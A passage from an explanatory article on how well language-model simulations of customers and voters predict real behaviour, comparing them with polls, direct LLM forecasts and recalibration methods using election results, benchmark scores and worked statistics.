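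The difference from the GPT-4 study does not prove that asking for a forecast is better than simulating people, because the models were newer and the experiments were different. But the difference does mean that a company can't cite Vivalt's results as support for its simulated customers. Recht, who is sceptical of simulated respondents, considers language models excellent at prediction and says the academic disagreements are about whether the models' answers measure anything in people.

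### Choosing between options and judging whether one works

A high correlation shows that a simulation tends to put options in the right order. If predicted and real effects follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.85 means the simulation ranks two randomly chosen options correctly 82% of the time. This falls to 67% at a correlation of 0.5 and 62% at 0.37.

Even a weak correlation between simulated and real effects can be useful when a mistake only wastes a test. Suppose a company has 20 versions of an advertisement, their real effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and it can test only three. If the correlation is 0.37 and the company picks the three with the largest simulated effects, their real effects will on average be 1.1 points higher than those of three chosen at random. Hewitt recommends using simulations this way, and told Miller that trust in the model matters less when the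 model only helps to choose what to test on people.

The correlation contains no information about whether any of the options works, because it stays the same when every prediction is doubled or raised by the same amount. Here are four simulated offers, with two sets of real effects that would each give a perfect correlation of 1:

| Offer | Simulated effect | Real effect if the simulation doubles everything | Real effect if the simulation adds 5 points |
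|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| B | 8 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| C | 4 points | 2 points | −1 point |
| D | 2 points | 1 point | −3 points |

Offer A is the best choice in both cases. But all four offers work in one case, while C and D drive customers away in the other.

Simulating more customers doesn't help to decide between these cases. Suppose the shop simulates 1,000 customers with offer B and 1,000 without it, and 73% buy with the offer and 65% without. The standard error of the 8-point difference is 2.1 points, so software that accounts only for sampling error would put the chance of a positive effect above 99.9%.

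A better probability can be calculated from the shrunken forecast of 4 points and the spread of the errors that remained after shrinking in past experiments. If those errors followed a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, the chance that the offer increases sales is 84%. If the offer has to raise sales by at least 3 points to pay for itself, the chance that it does is 60%.

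In the Amazon tests, which did not include this step, the simulated direction was right 70% of the time, but the simulated effects were so large that the probabilities calculated from them tended towards 0% or 100%. A tool that gave the simulated direction 99% in every test would have a Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for always giving 50%. Giving the simulated direction 70% every time would score 0.21.

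## Do simulated voters and customers predict what people then do?

Election results and sales records are a harder test for simulated people than surveys are. If researchers finalize a forecast before the event, the outcome cannot be in the language model's training data. These outcomes also show what people did, which may differ from what they said they would do.

### When people don't do what they say

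Psychologists call this difference the intention-behaviour gap. Going by figures from Ned Koh of Aaru, the gap was more than 50 percentage points in EY's survey about wealth managers. The Colgate-Palmolive study has the same limitation, because it compared simulated answers with stated intentions to buy, not sales.

Suppose 73% of the shop's customers say they will accept an offer. If 60% of them do, along with 5% of the others, then 45% of all customers accept. A simulation that gives 70% is within 3 points of the survey but 25 points above actual acceptance. The shop can't assume that the 60% will hold for its next product, since people may do what they said more often for a snack than for a gym membership.

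Aaru tries to avoid the problem by training its system on what people did, such as purchases and votes. According to Roytburg, Koh argues that competitors who train on survey answers also pick up the biases in those answers. The aim is sensible, and Aaru's simulated respondents came closer to Koh's figure than real respondents did. But Koh did not disclose how the system works, so outsiders can't tell whether the training data is the reason.

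Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* also objects that a simulated sample, unlike a poll, gathers no new data about people. Aaru gives its agents recent news, but the model still has to estimate how people reacted to it. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article for campaign professionals, argues that this is a bigger problem in politics than in consumer research, because opinions of a household product may hardly change in six months.

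### The 2026 Senate races

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* is the clearest test of simulated voters so far, and covers 14 competitive races. Verasight adjusted a table that divides the population into 21 million types of people to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. It then drew 1,000 personas per state from the table, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave probabilities for each persona's vote.

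Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day, so neither could reflect later events. All errors are in the lead of one candidate over the other:

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
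| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the remaining errors. For the simulation, the average lean accounts for nearly half of the mean squared error.

Using more personas would hardly have changed the lean, because it comes from the model, the prompt and the population table, which all the personas share. Drawing 1,000 personas adds a standard error of at most 3.2 points to the lead in each state, so even with infinitely many personas, the root-mean-square error would still be at least 7.7 points.

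This matters when someone turns the simulated lead into a probability. If the simulation puts a candidate 5 points ahead, software that allows only for sampling error would give that candidate about a 94% chance of winning. If forecasts like this typically miss by 8.3 points, the chance is only 73%.

The simulation was least accurate for young people, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. One possible reason is that a persona without a party or a voting record gives the model little information about how that person will vote. The simulation got the direction of most differences between groups right when compared with group results from CNN's Voter Poll (a correlation of 0.79), but it made the differences too small.

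Most pollsters' final surveys were much more accurate than the simulation, whose 8.3-point error corresponds to an average miss of about 7 points. Stevenson compared five pollsters' final surveys in the six toss-up races and found average misses from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. The comparison is unfair to the simulation, which had to forecast five weeks earlier and in more races.

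The evidence that polls beat simulations is weaker than the evidence that the simulation was inaccurate. The polls called only one more winner than the simulation. If all the errors were independent, two equally accurate methods would show a gap as large as the one between 8.3 and 6.4 about a third of the time. The errors are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Verasight also used preliminary returns from two days after the election, and the final counts may differ slightly.

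The ranking also depends on the year. The simulation was 1.9 points more Republican than the polls, which increased its error in an election where the polls already underestimated the Democrats. If the polls had instead leaned 3.8 points towards the Democrats, with everything else unchanged, the simulation would have leaned only 1.9 points towards them. Its root-mean-square error would then have been 6.3 points, slightly lower than the polls' 6.4.

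Verasight has a commercial interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people. After the election, it advertised that national polls using its data came within about 2 points of the House vote, while polling averages missed by more than 4. Verasight also built the simulation it was testing and had little to gain from making it as good as possible. But it describes its method publicly and fixed the forecasts before the election, so it could not pick the worst version afterwards. Companies that sell simulations could publish their own forecasts before the next election.

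### A simulation that favoured the Democrats

Other simulated voters erred in the opposite direction. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated a week of polling on the 2026 House elections for a forecasting series in a journal of the American Political Science Association. They gave each persona a biography and memories of important events, and gave some personas news as well. The model then decided whether each persona would vote and for whom, in several steps based on how people answer surveys. A statistical model turned the answers into national and district estimates.

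Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic details had favoured the Democrats less, so the richer descriptions moved the estimate towards the polls but well past them. Personas that used news favoured the Democrats more than those relying on memory, although this difference was very uncertain.

Morris projected that the Democrats would win the House vote by about 14 points. Measured against that projection, the simulation was about 5 points too high and the polling average about 5 points too low. Jonaitis and colleagues regard the 10-point gap between the two as a sign of left-wing bias. But the polls were a poor benchmark that year, because a simulation that matched them exactly would have looked excellent before the election and still been about 5 points too low.

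A single national result can't show which method is more accurate, but the two studies show how much the results depend on a simulation's design. Compared with the polls, Verasight's simulation was about 2 points more Republican, and this one was 10 points more Democratic. The studies covered different races and used different methods, so we can't tell which choice caused the difference. A campaign that buys a simulation can't assume it knows which party the error will favor.

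### Aaru's election forecasts

Unusually for a simulation company, Aaru let a news outlet publish its forecasts the day before an election. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) reports that Aaru simulated at least 1,000 voters in each of the seven swing states, gave them news up to the Sunday before the vote, and ran the simulation several times.

| State | Aaru's favourite | Chance of winning | Winner |
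|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump | 73.3% | Trump |
| North Carolina | Trump | 62.1% | Trump |
| Georgia | Trump | 61.8% | Trump |
| Michigan | Harris | 63.3% | Trump |
| Nevada | Harris | 53.4% | Trump |
| Pennsylvania | Harris | 52.4% | Trump |
| Wisconsin | Harris | 50.9% | Trump |

Aaru also forecast three Senate races. It gave the Republicans a 92.5% chance of winning in Montana and 93.6% in Nebraska, and both won. It gave Sherrod Brown a 54.2% chance in Ohio, but he lost.

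Aaru's Brier score for the seven states is 0.226, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Aaru picked the wrong winner in four of them, but three of those forecasts were close to 50%, so they scored only slightly worse than a 50% forecast would have. The score is weak evidence about Aaru's skill either way, because the states moved together and their results are far from seven independent outcomes.

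Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink defended the forecast in Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024), saying that "a coin flip is a coin flip" and that the result was within the margin of error. He also said that AI polling was still more accurate than traditional polling.

Fink is right that Trump's victory doesn't refute a forecast that gave Harris a 53% chance of winning, and other forecasters had also slightly favored her. But neither result would have refuted a forecast this close to 50%, so it can't support the claim that Aaru is more accurate than polls. The margin of error is also irrelevant, because for a chance of winning it covers only sampling error.

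The rest of Aaru's public record is mixed. AIM Research's *Are AI Bots the New Voters?* reports that its agents predicted Nikki Haley would win the 2024 New Hampshire Republican primary, which Trump won by 11 points. Fink blamed too much reliance on polling data, which is puzzling because the polls also had Trump well ahead. According to Semafor's *No people, no problem*, Aaru projected in mid-September 2024 that Harris would win the national popular vote by 4.2 points. Trump won it by about 1.5 points, though opinions may have changed in the seven weeks before the election.

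The successes are harder to evaluate. Aaru's competitor neuroflash credits it with coming within 371 votes of the result of a New York congressional primary in June 2024, using about 5,000 agents. With that many agents, sampling error alone is about 0.7 percentage points, or 700 votes for every 100,000 cast, so a match this close probably took some luck.

Roytburg reports that Aaru later simulated nearly 2 million voters in New York's mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. But neuroflash points out that only about 1.03 million people voted in the June 2025 primary, while 2,055,921 voted in the November general election. The claim may be about the general election. It is also unclear whether the 2,000-vote difference was in turnout or in one candidate's total, and whether anyone outside Aaru saw the forecast before the election.

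If the miss of 2,000 was in one candidate's total, it was about 0.1% of the votes. Even if Aaru had known that each voter had exactly a 50% chance of choosing the candidate, chance alone would typically have moved the total by about 700 votes. A miss of 2,000 leaves almost no room for model error, so one result this close is a poor guide to the error a client should expect next time.

Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans used Aaru in the 2026 campaign to ask simulated voters about candidates and Trump's handling of issues. Aaru does not appear to have published a forecast of the midterms, which would have been its best chance to show whether the system had improved since 2024.

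### Predicting one person's next click

Recorded actions by individuals provide far more outcomes to test predictions against than elections do. In the study of the Luxembourgish news site, two versions of the Ministral model did worse than a simple rule at predicting whether a user would like or dislike a comment. Schwager and colleagues then fine-tuned both on 57,185 reactions by 3,247 users and tested them on 13,759 reactions by 783 other users. For each prediction, they gave the model between 3 and 72 of the user's earlier reactions.

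The probability comes from the model's next-token probabilities for "1" (like) and "0" (dislike), scaled to add up to 100%. A token is one of the fragments in which a language model writes. The calibration gap is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, after sorting the predictions into bands by confidence:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
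| The user's past share of likes | 59% | 6.4 points | 0.248 |
| Smaller model | 49% | 16.5 points | 0.281 |
| Larger model | 54% | 20.0 points | 0.294 |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned | 71% | 0.9 points | 0.188 |
| Larger model, fine-tuned | 76% | 0.6 points | 0.162 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger model's average confidence was 72% when it was wrong and 75% when it was right. Afterwards, the figures were 66% and 78%, so its confidence had become a useful sign of which predictions to trust. A gap of 0.6 points is about what a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance with this many independent test cases.

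Since 61% of all reactions were likes, predicting a 61% chance of a like for every comment would give a Brier score of about 0.238, better than the simple rule in the table. The larger fine-tuned model's error is still about a third lower than that.

But Schwager and colleagues split the training and test data by user, not by date, so the same comment could appear in both, and the models may have learned which comments were popular. A shop that launches a new offer has no earlier reactions to learn from, so a test of that situation would have to use only comments written after the training period. The study also covers only one website and one family of models, so the same training may help less elsewhere.

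To run this test, a company needs the model's probabilities, which suppliers do not always reveal. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 69% of the time without fine-tuning, but Schwager and colleagues could not check its calibration because Google does not provide the model's probabilities. A company could estimate them from repeated runs, at a higher cost.

Good results on likes may not carry over to decisions that cost money. Amazon's simulated customers clicked far more in response to changes than real ones did, and the Stanford twins did no better in games for real money than a forecast of the average choice. Health decisions may differ from both. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026) mentions CVS's 400,000 digital twins as a way to improve how reliably patients take their medicine, but doesn't compare the twins' predictions with what patients did. A pharmacy chain could record the predictions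 and check them against later prescription refills.

### How many outcomes a calibration test needs

Suppose a tool gives many events a 70% chance, but only 60% of such events happen in the long run. A company has to see enough outcomes to distinguish a true rate of 60% from an unlucky run at a true rate of 70%.

If the tool is calibrated, the observed share in n independent cases has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n). The company can conclude that the tool is miscalibrated if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 70%, which would happen only about 5% of the time to a calibrated tool. For an 80% chance of catching a true 60%, the required number is:

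n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 172

Smaller samples usually miss the problem:

| Resolved cases | Shares compatible with a calibrated 70% | Chance of detecting a true 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% to 83% | About one in three |
| 100 | 61% to 79% | Just over half |
| 172 | 63% to 77% | About four in five |
| 500 | 66% to 74% | Almost certain |

Larger errors take far fewer cases to detect. If events forecast at 70% happen only half the time, about 44 cases are enough to detect the error, but if they happen 65% of the time, it takes about 680. A tool that also gives forecasts of 20%, 40% and 90% needs a similar check at each level, unless the company assumes that the errors follow a common pattern.

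The cases also have to be independent. Suppose each Senate election provides 14 forecasts of 70%, and the outcomes within an election have a correlation of 0.1. The 14 races then count as about six independent ones under the formula for effective sample size. The company would need about 28 elections, which would take 56 years.

The result of a one-off event is very weak evidence of how probable it was, although a surprise can count heavily against a very confident forecast. Before the 2026 House election, the forecasts Morris listed gave the Democrats between an 84% and a 98% chance of winning. Suppose someone thought beforehand that 84% and 98% were equally likely to be right. The Democratic victory would raise their belief in the 98% figure only from 50% to 54%, whereas a defeat would have lowered it to 11%.

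A company with many customers can collect 172 outcomes in a day. But if all of those customers receive the same offer, the outcomes test the model only on that offer, and the model's error may be different on the next one. To test a forecast that a whole product launch has a 70% chance of success, the company needs outcomes from many launches.

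## Is it better to ask a language model for the probability directly?

A company can also give a language model the offer, the price and the results of earlier offers, and ask directly how likely it is that at least 700 of 1,000 customers will accept. For single events, this method has a much better record than simulating people and counting their responses. In live tests, the best direct forecasts are now about as accurate as those of expert human forecasters, and none of the simulations of voters or customers described so far has a comparable record. But very few studies have tried both methods on the same outcomes.

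In a simulation, the model plays one customer at a time and the probability is the share who give a particular answer, whereas in a direct forecast the model estimates the probability as an outside observer. The same model can produce very different results with the two methods. For example, the models that answered "heads" in every simulated coin flip could presumably have stated that the chance was 50%. Asking directly doesn't correct a model's mistaken information about customers, though, because both methods rely on the same information.

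### How a direct forecasting system works

The simplest systems use a single prompt. The forecasting site Metaculus publishes the prompt for its own bots. It contains the question, some background, the rules for deciding the answer, the date and a summary of the news. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

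Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a more elaborate system built at the investment firm Bridgewater:

1. Ten copies of a language model search the news separately, and each chooses its next search in light of what it has already found.
2. Each copy reasons about its evidence and gives a probability.
3. The system averages the ten probabilities.
4. A supervisor model looks for disagreements between the ten, such as different figures for how often similar events happen, and searches for the facts. Its forecast replaces the average only if it is highly confident in the change.
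5. A fixed formula moves the result away from 50%, because the models' probabilities tend to be too cautious.

This table shows what the steps contributed on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting systems:

| Step | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
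| Moving the average away from 50% | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

The supervisor helped only because it looked up facts. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own without looking anything up scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

### What averaging repeated forecasts gains

Suppose a model answers the same question three times with 60%, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, the three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.0967, while their mean, 70%, scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.4967 and 0.49. Averaging the forecasts lowers the score by 0.0067 either way, which is their variance. Because variance is never negative, averaging can't make the expected Brier score worse, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also proves.

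The gain soon levels off. Averaging n forecasts achieves 1 − 1/n of the largest possible gain, which is 80% with five forecasts and 90% with ten. Alur and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a second set of questions, where the Brier score fell sharply between one forecast and five, and only a little more by fifteen.

Ten forecasts improved the score in the table by 0.0042, so infinitely many would improve it by about 0.0047, to 0.1135. The rest of the error comes from what the model gets wrong every time and from how the events happened to turn out. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found a similar gain for a model trained to forecast. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered its Brier score from about 0.165 to 0.161 on 965 questions.

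A gain of 0.0047 also means that repeated forecasts of one question typically differ from their mean by about 7 percentage points. A simulated customer's reply is much noisier because it counts as either 0% or 100%. If the model's own probability is 73%, the average of about 42 simulated replies is as steady as one such direct forecast.

### How accurate direct forecasts are in late 2026

ForecastBench consists of questions about events that have not happened yet, so a language model cannot have seen the answers in its training data or find them by searching. Its market questions come from prediction sites such as Polymarket, and its dataset questions come from records such as share prices. It compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

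In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later projected that the two would draw level in November 2026. But in July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems already did not differ significantly from the superforecasters. The best of these, from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

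ForecastBench now publishes an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports 69.3 for the superforecasters that month and 67.7 for the company's own model, which placed fourth. These correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.094 and 0.104.

The evidence on the human side of this comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust all the scores for difficulty. *The copier line* (2026) reports that only 57 of their market questions had been resolved by August 2026, and puts their adjusted Brier score on these at about 0.060. A few months earlier, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) had given it as 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI system. The superforecasters made no new forecasts in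 between, so the change must come from newly resolved questions or from the adjustment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, but *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes the fair objection that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually come out ahead by chance.

Metaculus's early 2026 tournament is a better comparison, because professional forecasters and bots answered the same 99 questions. On a scale where 0 means equal accuracy and negative scores favour the professionals, a team of the best bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. These scores can't be converted into Brier scores. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The best bot scored −4.51 on its own. Averaging it with other strong bots, in teams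 of two to ten, raised the score to about −2, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

Prediction markets are harder to beat. On 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, the Bridgewater system had a Brier score of 0.126, compared with 0.111 for market prices. An average of the two that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, so the system added information that the prices lacked. In a live test on 64 markets, the system scored 0.100 and the prices 0.111, but that is too few questions to show which was better.

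A shop would lack much of the information behind these scores. On 76 market questions, Alur and colleagues got 0.116 from a language model with neither search nor market prices, 0.085 with search and 0.075 with both. The price alone scored 0.096, so a system given the price can do well just by repeating it. A new offer at one shop has no betting market and hardly any news coverage, so the company has to supply the evidence itself and should expect less accurate forecasts until its own outcomes show otherwise. The closest evidence for its situation is Vivalt's test, in which models forecast the results of economics experiments from the plans alone and clearly beat a forecast of no effect.

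### Confident mistakes in FutureSim

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, May 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day. Language-model agents could search articles published up to the simulated date, and revised their forecasts on 330 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Nepal. For each question, they had to come up with up to five possible answers and give each a probability. GPT 5.5 did best, and the answer it rated most likely was right 25% of the time. Several other models scored worse than they would have by making no forecasts.

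Among GPT 5.5's wrong final answers, 27.4% had a probability of at least 0.5, and 9.1% had at least 0.75. These percentages alone don't measure calibration, because they leave out the right answers. A forecaster that gives every answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet all of its wrong answers have a probability above 0.75. A low percentage doesn't prove skill either, since another model, GLM 5.1, forecast poorly even though only 3.7% of its wrong answers had a probability above 0.5.

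Combined with the 25% accuracy, however, the figures do point to overconfidence. GPT 5.5 got about 82 questions right and 248 wrong. It gave about 23 of the wrong answers a probability of at least 0.75, and another 45 a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. With that many wrong answers, a calibrated forecaster should have at least three right answers for every wrong one in the higher range and at least one for every wrong one in the lower range, or at least 114 in total. GPT 5.5 had only 82 right answers at any level of confidence. Chance may explain part of the gap. We would need the number of right answers at each level to calculate how often its 80% forecasts come true.

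This is the opposite of the excessive caution that Alur and colleagues found on yes/no questions. The models were different, and so was the task. An agent that has to think of the possible answers itself can overlook the right one. A correction that moves every forecast away from 50% could therefore improve one system and harm another.

Revising old forecasts also worked less well than making new ones. When GPT 5.5 answered each question separately, one day before the outcome, its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 24.8% when it updated its forecasts throughout the three months. A company that wants a new probability after a competitor cuts its prices should probably ask again without showing the model its earlier answer.

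### How backtests mislead

In a backtest, a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. The results are available immediately, but the outcomes can leak into the test through the training data, the search results or the choice of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the papers claiming that language models beat superforecasters rely on backtests.

Choosing questions from after a model's training data ends solves only the first problem. The model may still search the web, and a search restricted to old articles can return a page that someone has since updated. Alur and colleagues describe a model asked to forecast, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. It searches for "Google stock price analysis" and gets an article that mentions the later price. They say, citing Paleka and colleagues (2025), that a reliable cut-off is surprisingly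 hard to enforce.

They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. If each forecast used 20 results and the leaks were independent, 28% of forecasts would include at least one leak. The leaks seem to have done little harm here, since removing every suspicious forecast changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Goel and colleagues found faults in the date filters of commercial search services, so they avoided the problem by using an archive of dated articles.

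An archive doesn't help if hindsight affects the choice of questions. *FutureSim*'s questions come from news articles, which are mostly about things that happened. If a journalist reports that a ministry has a new head, the report can become a question about who will be appointed, but few articles report that a ministry still has the old one. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, often predicted outcomes such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score, although in real life that would often be a sensible forecast. A company makes the same mistake if it tests a system only on products that reached the shops, because the system never has to forecast a cancelled launch.

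Live tests avoid all of these leaks, but they take as long as the events do.

### Simulation and direct questions on the same outcomes

*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) argues for forecasting a group's beliefs directly, partly because simulating each person is expensive and has "brittle calibration". Few studies have tested this claim by using both methods on the same outcomes.

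The largest comparison is by Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*. They took five real events, including the US tariff increases and a harassment dispute at a Chinese university, and replaced the names and shifted the dates so that models couldn't easily recognise them. At 25 points in each event, the systems gave probabilities for what would happen next and predicted dates. One of the systems was MiroFish, an open-source forecaster that simulates people on social media. It ran on the language model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which also answered the same questions alone:

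| System | Probabilities | Dates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao alone | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Doubao with MiroFish's simulation | 63.7 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| Doubao agents that debate | 58.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |

A perfect score is 100, and simple guesses score about 50. The simulation made almost no difference, while a better model added more than 11 points. Even in the university dispute, where public reaction mattered most, the simulation raised the score for probabilities by only 0.7 points and lowered the score for dates by 0.8.

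The test covers only one simulator, running on one of the weaker models. Probabilities are scored by the plain difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration, so a gap of 0.6 points could reflect more extreme forecasts rather than more accurate ones. Each system answered every question only once, so the study doesn't show how well counting outcomes over many runs would work.

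The advertising group WPP tried using MiroFish to predict the stock market's daily direction. According to WPP's *MiroFish*, the simulation and a single call to Google's Gemini agreed whenever both predicted a direction. WPP had also asked for the shares expected to rise most, which Gemini's output included and the simulation's did not. The trial was small, and the market's direction is hard for anyone to predict.

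Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared two ways of estimating how a population's answers are distributed. Özkan described four situations to a language model and either asked once for the share of Turkish people who would choose each option, or had 40 simulated people choose one option each. The most popular option got 36% on average with the direct question and 69% with the simulated people. Özkan had no real answers for these situations, so the gap doesn't show which method was more accurate.

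In a comparison with real survey answers from Turkey, asking the model for the distribution came 7 to 10 percentage points closer than simulating single answers. But the requested distributions were too spread out, with 1.26 to 1.37 times the standard deviation of the real answers, while the simulated answers had about half. In a test on a past Turkish election, asking directly for the result came within about 5 points of it, while simulated voters gave 88% to a party that had won 42.6%. Özkan attributes the direct method's success to recall, since the result was well known before the model's training ended.

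A company that wants to keep its simulated people can still ask them for probabilities. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models descriptions of real survey participants and asked for either the person's answer or the probability of each possible answer. They compared the combined responses with the real distribution on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst possible. On US social attitudes, single answers scored 0.056 to 0.090 and probabilities scored 0.011 to 0.023. On values in 63 countries, the three models that mostly gave usable replies scored 0.27 to 0.38 with single answers and 0.037 to 0.046 with probabilities.

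If each simulated person gives only their most likely answer, the totals miss the less likely options. Asking for the probability of each answer keeps those options in the totals. Neither format predicted individuals better than a table of how people with the same demographic details usually answer, so asking for probabilities improves only the totals.

### When simulation could add something

Direct forecasts may be weaker when the outcome depends on many people's preferences. Goel and colleagues compared some of GPT 5.5's forecasts with Polymarket prices, and two of the forecasts that did much worse than the market were about the Grammy awards and a British by-election. Two cases are weak evidence, but companies sell simulated people to predict this kind of event.

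Simulation has the clearest advantage in principle when **people react to each other**. A program can follow week by week how purchases spread between friends, although the result depends on whether the simulated customers influence each other as much as real ones do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) warns that simulated groups can reach the same overall outcome as people through different individual behaviour. In that case, a matching outcome may be informative for very similar situations, but it gives little reason to trust the simulation once the rules change.

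**Untried interventions** are another reason often given for using simulation. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on jobs, points out that historical data come from the institutions and technology of their time, while simulated workers can be placed in conditions that have never existed. It recommends this mainly for generating and testing hypotheses. The evidence on whether simulations can estimate the size of an effect is discouraging. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), models fine-tuned on a pilot study largely copied the pilot's differences between treatments. The simulated participants slightly improved the precision of the real trial but could not show how large the treatment's effect was.

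Simulation is also useful for **whole distributions and combinations of events**. Suppose a company wants to know how likely each of two branches is to run out of stock, how likely both are to run out, and what the shortages would cost. If it asks a language model for each figure separately, the answers might contradict each other. In a simulation, all the figures come from the same runs, so they are at least consistent.

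A direct forecast can supply the uncertain number and ordinary code can work out the consequences, so for this purpose the simulation doesn't need a language model to play the customers. If the forecast is that 58% of customers will accept, and in each run the program shifts that rate for all customers by the same random error, typically 15 points, then at least 700 of 1,000 customers accept in about 21% of runs.

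A company that pays for simulated customers can cheaply test whether they predict better than asking the model directly. Before each launch, it gives the same language model the same information, asks for the probability ten times and records the average next to the simulation's figure. Once enough launches have outcomes, it compares the Brier scores of the two forecasts. If the simulation's score is no better, asking ten times was at least as accurate as the thousands of runs the company paid for.

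## Can human data correct a simulated probability?

A company that records its simulation frequencies and what happened afterwards can use that record to correct its next forecast. Without a record, it can ask a few hundred real people the same question and use their answers to correct the simulated ones. Both methods can remove errors that more simulation runs would not. But a correction only holds for cases like those it was based on, and so far simulated answers have replaced few human ones.

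### Recalibration from past outcomes

Recalibration is a fitted rule that maps a model's raw probabilities to ones that match past frequencies. The usual rule works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%:

log(q/(1 − q)) = a + b · log(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the simulation frequency and q is the corrected probability. A computer finds the values of a and b that make the past outcomes most likely, much as weather forecasters fit their regressions to recent temperatures. a moves all the forecasts up or down. A b between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme, and a b above 1 makes them more extreme. If the fit gives a = −0.2 and b = 0.5, the corrections are:

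| Simulation frequency | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 73% | 57% |
| 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 89% |

A frequency of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the formula would leave it at 100%. A common fix is to add half a purchase and half a refusal to the counts before applying the formula. With the same a and b, 1,000 purchases in 1,000 runs then become 97%, and 10 in 10 become 79%. Because the result depends on how many runs there are, the company should use the same number of runs to fit the curve and to make new forecasts.

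The logistic curve may have the wrong shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher simulation frequency never means a lower probability. It sorts the past cases by simulation frequency and averages the outcomes of neighbouring groups wherever the group with the higher frequency had the lower success rate. Suppose three equal-sized groups of launches had simulation frequencies of about 60%, 70% and 80%, and their success rates were 50%, 65% and 55%. The method merges the top two groups and gives both 60%. It can follow any rising curve, but it needs more outcomes than the logistic curve does because it estimates each step only from the cases near it.

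Neither method can make the simulation better at separating products that sell from products that fail. If the simulation gives 80% to a product that fails and 40% to one that sells, no rising curve will put them in the right order. If the simulation frequencies contain no information, b should be near 0, and every launch gets the base rate, which is the share of all past launches that succeeded.

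### Shrinking towards the base rate

A short record gives only a rough estimate of b. Suppose the true b is 0.5 and about two thirds of the simulation frequencies lie between 27% and 73%. With 20 past launches, the 95% interval for b runs from roughly −0.4 to 1.4, so the company can't tell whether its simulation is worthless or too cautious. With 100 launches the interval is about 0.1 to 0.9, and with 400 it is about 0.3 to 0.7. 400 customers who all receive the same offer don't count as 400 launches.

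When outcomes are few, the company should therefore pull its estimates towards the base rate:

q = (s + m · r)/(n + m)

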